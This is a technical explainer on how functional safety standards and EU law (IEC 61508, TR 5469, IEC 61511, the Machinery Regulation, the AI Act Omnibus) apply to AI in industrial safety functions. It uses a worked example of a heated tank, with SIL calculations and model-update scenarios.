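The report recommends architectures such as Simplex, safety filters, and groups of models that vote, and it treats a system that tolerates a failure as preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI. The report also states that simple output limits can restrict a component so much that it merely imitates the limiter, and that they are usually unsuitable for equipment that responds slowly, such as the tank with the delayed heater.

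TR 5469 is guidance, so a manufacturer can't claim to conform to it. ISO and IEC are turning it into requirements in a technical specification, TS 22440. The project notice, BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, lists three cases: AI within a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects a system using AI, and AI used to develop and check safety functions. According to the notice, the lack of requirements in existing standards makes it hard for industries to adopt AI.

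### What the third edition will cover

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". According to the scope of Part 1, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software when combined with the additional requirements in TS 22440. That sentence omits class III. A note adds that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class.

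A manufacturer could therefore obtain a SIL assessment for a computer that runs a language model, but Part 1 provides no way to obtain one for the model's decisions. A plant could still use the model if a conventional safety function protected the equipment.

The draft of Part 3, which covers software, contradicts this by including classes I, II and III in its scope. This looks more like an editing mistake than a decision to admit class III software, because the sentence is garbled and refers readers to TR 5469, which states that no adequate methods are known for that class. The final text should settle the question, and until then a supplier shouldn't rely on the wider scope.

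The published dates for the new edition also conflict. IEC sent Part 1 to national committees for a vote on 14 February 2025, but The 61508 Association still describes the drafts for vote as due in early 2026. Catalogues list September 2026 as the publication date for several parts, but that date was a forecast. According to the most recent record, IEC closed the final vote on Part 1 on 13 November 2026, and the standard was still in development in December. Publication in early 2027, as expected, is therefore plausible, and until then assessors work with the 2010 edition.

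TS 22440 is further behind. Comments on the committee draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which contains worked examples, closed only in April 2026. The new IEC 61508 may therefore be published before the complete specification it depends on for class II.

### Separating control from protection

IEC 61511 applies these principles to process plants. The set IEC sells (IEC, 2026) still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment. The standard requires the safety instrumented system to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that the control system can't compromise it. If the failure of a shared thermometer could both cause overheating and disable the protection against it, the plant may use that thermometer only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

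The standard also requires engineers to assume that a control system causes dangerous situations at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years, unless they develop the system itself to safety standards. This minimum applies however well the controller performs, so an excellent test score doesn't let engineers assume a lower rate for an AI.

Assessors check the separation directly. Lundteigen's example checklist covers whether the design separates safety functions from other functions in both hardware and software, whether outputs stay in the safe state until someone resets them, and whether the engineers have calculated the response time for each hazard. IEC 61511 describes five stages of assessment. The plant must pass one before start-up and repeat another at regular intervals, for example every five years.

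### Machines, robots and household devices

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the latest version of IEC 62061, covers safety functions that act often or continuously. It excludes the design of complex programmable subsystems, so a machine builder can use it to connect a certified safety controller to a guard switch, but not to develop a neural network as a new safety device. It also requires independent software checks and periodic tests.

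ISO 13849 covers similar functions but grades them by performance level, from a to e. Level d allows the same rate of dangerous failures per hour as SIL 2, and level e the same rate as SIL 3. ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020) gives further guidance, partly to help data scientists and safety engineers understand each other. For industrial robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 states the functional safety requirements more explicitly and adds security requirements where an attack could make the robot dangerous.

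Household controls follow IEC 60730, which divides control functions into three classes. Safety doesn't depend on class A functions. Class B functions prevent unsafe operation of an appliance, and class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions. The thermal cut-out of an unvented water heater belongs to class C. The standard allows connected controls to exchange data as long as this doesn't compromise a class B or C function. A heating app can therefore change the water temperature but must not be able to disable the cut-out.

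The security standard IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones and normally keeps safety equipment in a separate one. The draft of IEC 61508 requires teams to consider malicious and unauthorized actions in the hazard analysis and refers them to IEC 62443 for details. Someone who could raise the trip point of the tank's interlock to 120 °C over the network would defeat the interlock without touching the heater. The simplest protection is to give the interlock no network connection.

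ASTM F3269 directly addresses runtime assurance. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for drones and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. It applies to aircraft with a function too complex for the usual assurance methods. The design is essentially Simplex, with a trusted monitor, a switch and a trusted recovery function. The tank's engineers could use this design, but they would still need to show an assessor that the monitor, switch and recovery function meet the standards for process plants.

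### The tank with the AI outside the cut-out

Suppose an AI in the cloud chooses the tank's temperature setpoint, and the PLC calculates the heater power. Neither has a SIL. The interlock is now an independent cut-out with its own sensors, logic unit and contactor, and it trips above 80.5 °C. The hazard team decides that toxic vapour may escape at most once in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 times a year.

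If the AI and PLC together cause overheating 10⁻⁵ times an hour, this happens 0.0876 times a year. The cut-out may then fail on at most

0.0005 / 0.0876 = 0.0057

of these occasions, which is in the SIL 2 range.

The plant also has to support the figure of 10⁻⁵ with evidence. With no earlier record, this takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years on one tank, and retraining the AI starts the count again. Without this evidence, the cautious assumption is that the AI pushes the tank towards its limit constantly. The vapour then escapes as soon as the cut-out fails, so the cut-out may have at most

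0.0005 / 8,760 = 5.7 × 10⁻⁸

dangerous failures per hour. This requires SIL 3.

The higher level makes the cut-out much more expensive. In Lundteigen's worked example for a pressure vessel, the sensor and the logic unit are type B, with safe failure fractions of 85% and 95%, and the valve is type A with 62%. If the tank's thermometer, logic unit and contactor have the same figures, the table of device limits gives these numbers:

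| Part | Needed for SIL 2 | Needed for SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometers | 2 | 3 |
| Logic units | 1 | 2 |
| Contactors | 1 | 2 |

The engineers can avoid this by having the PLC limit the AI's influence. Suppose the PLC rejects any setpoint above 78 °C and uses the tank equation to calculate the power needed to reach the setpoint in a minute. With the worst disturbance, the temperature then reaches at most 78.5 °C, two degrees below the trip point. No setpoint from the AI can trigger the cut-out as long as the PLC and its thermometer work and the disturbance stays within its bound. The PLC and thermometer have long service records in other plants, so the 10⁻⁵ figure is much easier to support.

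The limit in the PLC has no SIL, but with it in place, a SIL 2 cut-out is sufficient. If the AI can't change the PLC's program, the limit also gives the engineers a good argument that the AI is at level D. They can then retrain the AI without reopening the whole safety case.

The calculation for the cut-out itself is ordinary engineering. Suppose its contactor develops a hidden fault once in a million hours and a technician tests it once a year. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the probability that the contactor fails when needed is

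10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044

This leaves about 0.0013 for the thermometers and the logic unit. If that is too little, testing the contactor every six months would halve its share.

The assessor also needs evidence that the developers guarded against design mistakes. For the cut-out, this includes the hazard analysis, a specification ("heater off above 80.5 °C, until a person resets it"), the program, its tests or proof, and records of who checked what. The assessor doesn't need the AI's training data or its error rate.

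### The tank with the AI inside the cut-out

A large tank can have a hot layer that a single thermometer misses. Suppose a supplier offers a network that estimates the hottest temperature in the liquid from eight sensors on the tank wall, and uses this estimate to open the contactor. This could be a real safety improvement, but the AI is now at level A1, and the evidence has gaps:

| Evidence | Simple cut-out | Cut-out with the network |
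|---|---|---|
| Specification | One threshold on one reading | No complete list of fill levels, flows and liquids that it must handle |
| Link from requirement to design | Each line of the program has a stated purpose | No link from a requirement to individual weights |
| Formal proof | Covers every reading | Can limit the output for given readings, but can't show that the estimate matches the real hot spot |
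| Random hardware failures | Known failure rates | Known failure rates |
| Effect of a change | Easy to review | Retraining can change every output |
| Independence from the controller | Separate sensors and logic | Doubtful if both models learned from the same data |

Tests could supply part of the missing evidence. If the entire remaining allowance of 0.0013 went to the network, about 2,300 realistic overheating tests without a miss would support that figure with 95% confidence. A test rig could run that many in a year at six or seven a day. SIL 2 is therefore much more achievable for such a function than the hourly dangerous failure rates discussed earlier, which testing could not practically demonstrate. The result would apply only if the tests resembled future overheating, and the assessor would still ask for the specification and design evidence.

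Field experience is harder to collect. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from Exida, a certification company, that a device needs 30 million hours of use in at least ten applications before its record can count as proof of reliability. Retraining a neural network is a large software upgrade, and a software upgrade can invalidate that record.

A buyer who doesn't read what a certificate covers can miss these gaps. TR 5469 gives the example of TensorRT, NVIDIA software that converts a trained network into a program for running it. The report describes TensorRT as certified, while developers typically build and train the network with uncertified tools. The certificate supports the claim that the computer runs the network correctly, but a network that has learned to ignore a hot layer will miss it every time, even when run correctly. The buyer of an "AI safety sensor" should therefore check whether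 the certificate names the complete detection function, with its SIL and operating conditions, or only the chip and the software that runs the network.

A plant can keep its simple cut-out and add the neural network as an extra device that can open the contactor but never close it. TR 5469 places AI at level C if it clearly adds protection and its failure isn't critical to the accepted level of risk.

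This works only if the risk calculation doesn't rely on the network. If hot layers are common and the simple cut-out can't detect them, its risk calculation was wrong from the start, and the plant has to stir the tank, add thermometers or lower the trip point.

### What an assessor can accept

Assessors work through detailed lists. CASS Scheme Association's *CASS-508-SW* (2023), a checklist for software under IEC 61508, has targets numbered up to 45. Eighteen concern design and development, seven concern verification, and four concern later modifications. Proofs, monitors and overrides can each supply some of this evidence:

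| Method | What it can support | What the assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the cut-out's program | The program meets its specification | Evidence that the specification, sensors and contactor are right |
| Proof about a network | One property for a stated range of inputs | Evidence for everything the property leaves out |
| Simulation, including a digital twin | Behaviour in many rare or dangerous situations | Evidence that the simulator matches the plant |
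| Monitor that only raises an alarm | Early detection, data on how often problems occur | A defined response and time for an operator to carry it out |
| Independent override | The safety function itself | A SIL assessment of the whole chain from sensor to contactor |
| Log of interventions | The assumed rate of demands | Proof that the log is complete |

An override is the strongest of these because it can be the safety function. IEC 61508 already lists monitors of a different design from the function they monitor as an architecture technique. The monitor can run on the same computer as that function or on a separate one. If they share a computer, the team has to show that the monitored function can't interfere with the monitor's memory or delay it. A separate logic unit makes this much easier to show.

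An alarm alone is weaker evidence because a person has to respond to it. If a fault in a safety-critical sensor doesn't trip the system automatically, Lundteigen's checklist requires a safety-critical alarm and a clear instruction for the operator. The tank can heat up from 80 °C to about 97 °C in two minutes at full power. An operator in another building can't reliably prevent that, so an alarm couldn't replace the cut-out.

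When teams use simulation to test an AI, TR 5469 calls for them to check the simulator as well. They should check whether it suits the purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, calculates correctly and reproduces real measurements. An assessor would therefore want to see how well a digital twin like the one in the chemical plant experiment predicts the behavior of a real plant.

The third edition also adds independence requirements for the people who verify, validate and assess a system. A language model's review of its own program would be a poor substitute for an independent review.

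### Should AI stay outside the safety function?

The main argument for keeping AI out is simplicity. Analog Devices cites the computer scientist Tony Hoare's observation that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. An assessor can understand a threshold and a contactor in an afternoon. TR 5469 notes that even a reduced deep network has too many parameters for anyone to understand what each contributes to a requirement. It also says that some safety standards prohibit AI outright.

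Keeping AI out also leaves some risks higher than necessary, because simple sensors miss some hazards. Suppose a slow leak under the tank wets the wiring and causes a fire once in 100 years, and only a camera with a neural network can detect it in time. If the network catches nine leaks in ten, it reduces the rate to one fire in 1,000 years. A plant that rejects the network because it has no SIL keeps the rate at one fire in 100 years. TR 5469 gives such new ways to reduce risk as the reason to consider AI in safety functions.

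For the leak, the camera can cut the power without being part of the rated safety function, which gives both sides what they want. The practical obstacle is that a plant that buys the camera gets no credit for it in the risk calculation, so a cost-conscious manager may leave it out. Standards bodies could help by allowing a small, fixed credit for such a device, provided nobody uses the credit to remove existing protection.

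The mobile robot that has to tell people from boxes is a harder case. Failing to detect a person can lead directly to an injury, so the robot's network is part of the safety function even if its designers don't classify it that way. Stopping for every obstacle instead may make the robot useless in a crowded warehouse.

A better specification may help more here than a better network. TR 5469 notes that existing standards for protective sensors replace "detect every person" with measurable requirements, such as how many pixels or samples must return a value within a given tolerance. These requirements apply to any technology, including AI, but someone still has to show that meeting them is enough to protect a person who is crouching, carrying a box or sitting in a wheelchair.

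An assessor can find out how much a plant depends on its AI by assuming that the AI fails silently for a year and recalculating the risk. If the plant no longer meets its risk target, the AI is performing a safety function and needs the evidence required for one, even if the drawings show it outside the safety system. Otherwise, the AI doesn't need a safety integrity level (SIL).

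## Legal duties and government guidance

Technical standards are voluntary, but in the European Union, manufacturers that follow certain standards can much more easily show that a product is legal to sell.

### How a standard gains legal weight

EU product laws state what a product must achieve and leave most of the method to standards. For example, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires that a fault in a control system's hardware or logic doesn't lead to a hazardous situation, but it doesn't specify how many thermometers or contactors this takes.

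At the European Commission's request, European standards bodies write harmonised standards that fill in such details. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a product built to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A maker can use another method but must then show that the product meets the requirements without this presumption. Authorities can still order changes to a product that meets the requirements, or order its recall, if it endangers people.

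Before selling a machine, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE marking. Some products need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has approved to assess them:

| Product | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | Some safety components that use machine learning | Always a notified body |
| Annex I, Part B | Logic units for safety functions, devices that detect people | The maker, if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and the maker follows them; otherwise a notified body |
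| Not listed | Most other machinery | The maker |

The second row depends on standards that have been slow to arrive. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), in April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first list under the Regulation.

The heated tank alone is probably not machinery, because the definition requires a drive system and at least one moving part. With the motorised stirrer it is machinery, and the maker must then assess all its hazards, including the vapour. If a supplier sells the cut-out's simple logic unit separately as a safety component for machinery, the unit belongs in Part B.

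### Machine learning in the Machinery Regulation

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Part A of its first annex lists two categories of products that use machine learning. The first is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The second is machinery with such a system built in, if the system is not sold separately. For this machinery, the notified body assesses only the built-in system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A type-examination certificate, which a notified body issues after examining a design, lasts at most five years.

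An AI that only chooses the tank's setpoint is outside both categories because it doesn't perform a safety function. The network that estimates the hottest spot in the tank and opens the contactor performs a safety function, but its weights stay fixed after training. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those that learned only before sale.

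The wording gives some support to the narrower reading. Makers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, which fits a system that changes after sale. But the broader reading also has a good safety argument, because a fixed network can be just as hard to assess. A supplier of the hot-spot network should plan for assessment by a notified body until the question is settled.

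Official guidance on AI safety functions is not yet settled. IBF Solutions, a software vendor, tracks the Commission's guide on its page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The page reports that an expert group approved the chapter on cybersecurity and control systems on 5 November 2026. In October, the guide's editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The finished guide won't be legally binding.

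Under the Machinery Regulation, losing the network connection must not create a hazard or prevent a machine from stopping, whether or not the machine uses AI. The tank's expiry times and watchdog are meant to meet this requirement. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

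The Regulation also requires machines to keep records:

| Record | Applies to | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software installed after sale | All control systems | Five years after each upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | Machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection |
| Evidence of authorised or unauthorised changes to software or its configuration | All machinery | No period stated |

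The first two records exist only to show authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. The Regulation doesn't specify which data describe a decision. For the hot-spot network, a useful record would contain the eight sensor readings, the software version and the output, so that an investigator could repeat the calculation. At one decision a minute, this would be 525,600 short entries a year, which are easy to store. A camera system that makes ten decisions a second would produce about 315 million entries a year, each with an image.

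Industry groups asked for more time to meet the Machinery Regulation's new cybersecurity and software-log requirements. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the standards for these requirements would arrive too late for manufacturers to use. The groups also wanted to delay third-party assessment of AI until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide had clarified the topic. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both delays, and the EU granted neither when it amended the Regulation in July 2026.

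The complaint about clarity is fair, since makers of fixed networks can't be sure which assessment they need. But the proposed delay would also have covered safety components that keep learning after sale. These clearly belong in Part A and need an outside check the most.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act sets extensive requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act and postponing some of its dates. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports.

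An AI system in industrial equipment can be high-risk because of the product or because of its use. It is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs outside assessment for health or safety reasons. It can also be high-risk if it has a listed use, such as being a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, but its provider has to document the reasons.

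Both routes depend on what counts as a safety component, and the Omnibus changed that definition. It now excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, but covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its only purpose is to save energy.

Suppose a heating utility uses the tank, and an AI chooses the setpoint to reduce the electricity bill. If a bad setpoint could release the vapour, the AI is a safety component. But if the PLC's limit and the independent cut-out prevent this, the utility's supplier can argue that a failure of the AI endangers nobody. The Omnibus doesn't say whether to take such protection into account. The supplier can support its argument by recalculating the risk as a safety assessor would, assuming the AI has failed, but this doesn't provide legal certainty.

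Before the Omnibus, a vision system that detects people near a machine could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The Omnibus removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

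The main dates for the two laws are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other listed products, and the latest date for the matching machinery requirements |

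As of December 2026, none of the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems applies yet, and new machinery must still meet the 2006 directive. Companies that provide or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The Cyber Resilience Act adds cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. IBF Solutions lists these requirements as mandatory from 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets them also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

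### The joint guidance of December 2025

These EU laws mainly bind the companies that make and sell products. The guidance that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners published on 3 December 2025 is for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It is advice and creates no legal duties of its own. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks to the plant, and train staff accordingly.
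2. Consider whether there is a good case for using AI in the plant, and what it means for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance, testing and compliance procedures.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, and include AI in the plan for responding to incidents.

The agencies place predictive models mostly near the equipment and language models in the business systems. In one of their examples, a small model inside a PLC goes beyond analysis and helps maintain a known safe state. If the plant relies on that model for protection, the model performs a safety function and needs the evidence required for one, regardless of its size.

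The agencies want people to remain able to step in and the plant to have safe limits that don't depend on the AI. They say oversight can fail when a model becomes less accurate as production changes, or when false alarms distract operators and lead them into further mistakes. Plants may also need an audit trail of the AI's decisions for legal reasons, although a reliable one can be hard to produce.

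The guidance advises against using language models to make safety decisions. They are unsuitable partly because developers usually build in randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. Turning the randomness off would make the answers more repeatable but not more correct. A language model could still suggest a setpoint under this advice, provided that fixed logic enforces the limit.

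### When the maker updates the model

Suppose a company sells the stirred tank and its connected controller as one machine in 2027. An AI chooses the temperature setpoint, the PLC rejects any setpoint above 78 °C, and the independent cut-out trips above 80.5 °C. A year later, the company sends a retrained model over the network. Whether the original assessment still holds depends on what the update changes and who makes it.

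Under the Machinery Regulation, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

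Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine and must carry out a new conformity assessment. People who modify a machine for their own non-professional use are exempt.

| Update | Substantial modification? | Does the earlier assessment hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the setpoint model, as planned, and leaves the limits alone | No | Yes, for hazards that the fixed limits cover |
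| The plant installs its own model, raises the PLC limit to 82 °C and adds protection to make this safe | Yes, if this requires changes to the safety control system | No, the plant needs a new one |
| The maker retrains a network inside the cut-out, as planned | No | Not automatically, because the evidence concerns the old network |

In the first case, the safety argument for the vapour hazard never depended on the model, because the PLC and the cut-out keep the tank below 90 °C whatever setpoint the new version outputs. The maker still has to look for hazards that this limit doesn't prevent, such as Legionella in a hot-water tank that the new model keeps too cool to save energy. The original risk assessment should have set a minimum temperature as well, and the PLC should enforce it.

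In the second case, the PLC's new limit would let the tank reach 82.5 °C in normal operation, so the existing cut-out would keep tripping. To use the higher setpoints safely, the plant would have to redesign its protection. If that means adding protective devices and changing the safety control system, the plant legally becomes the manufacturer, even though it at first changed only software.

The third case shows why the definition of a substantial modification isn't a complete test. An update the maker planned can't meet the first condition, however much it changes the network. But the maker must still correct, withdraw or recall a machine if there is reason to believe it doesn't meet the requirements. If a notified body certified the old network, the usual rules for type-examination also require the maker to report changes that may affect conformity, and the new version may need further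 approval.

In all three cases, the machine must collect evidence of the software change. When the update affects safety software, the machine must also keep a log of the new version for five years. The maker should define in the original assessment what an update may change, such as the setpoint model's weights, and what it may not, such as the PLC's limit. The maker should also keep the previous version ready to restore.

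The answer can be different under the AI Act. If the heating utility's controller is high-risk because of its use, and the supplier first sold that model of controller before 2 December 2027, the new duties generally apply only after a significant change to its design. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining counts as one. A cautious supplier would treat retraining as a significant change if it affects how the controller behaves in situations that matter for safety.

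This transition rule means suppliers don't have to reassess every old system at once, but it also gives them a reason to keep an outdated model. If a retrained version would correct a dangerous error, delaying it to avoid new paperwork would leave people at greater risk. A separate cut-out reduces this risk because it protects against the vapour whichever version of the model is running.
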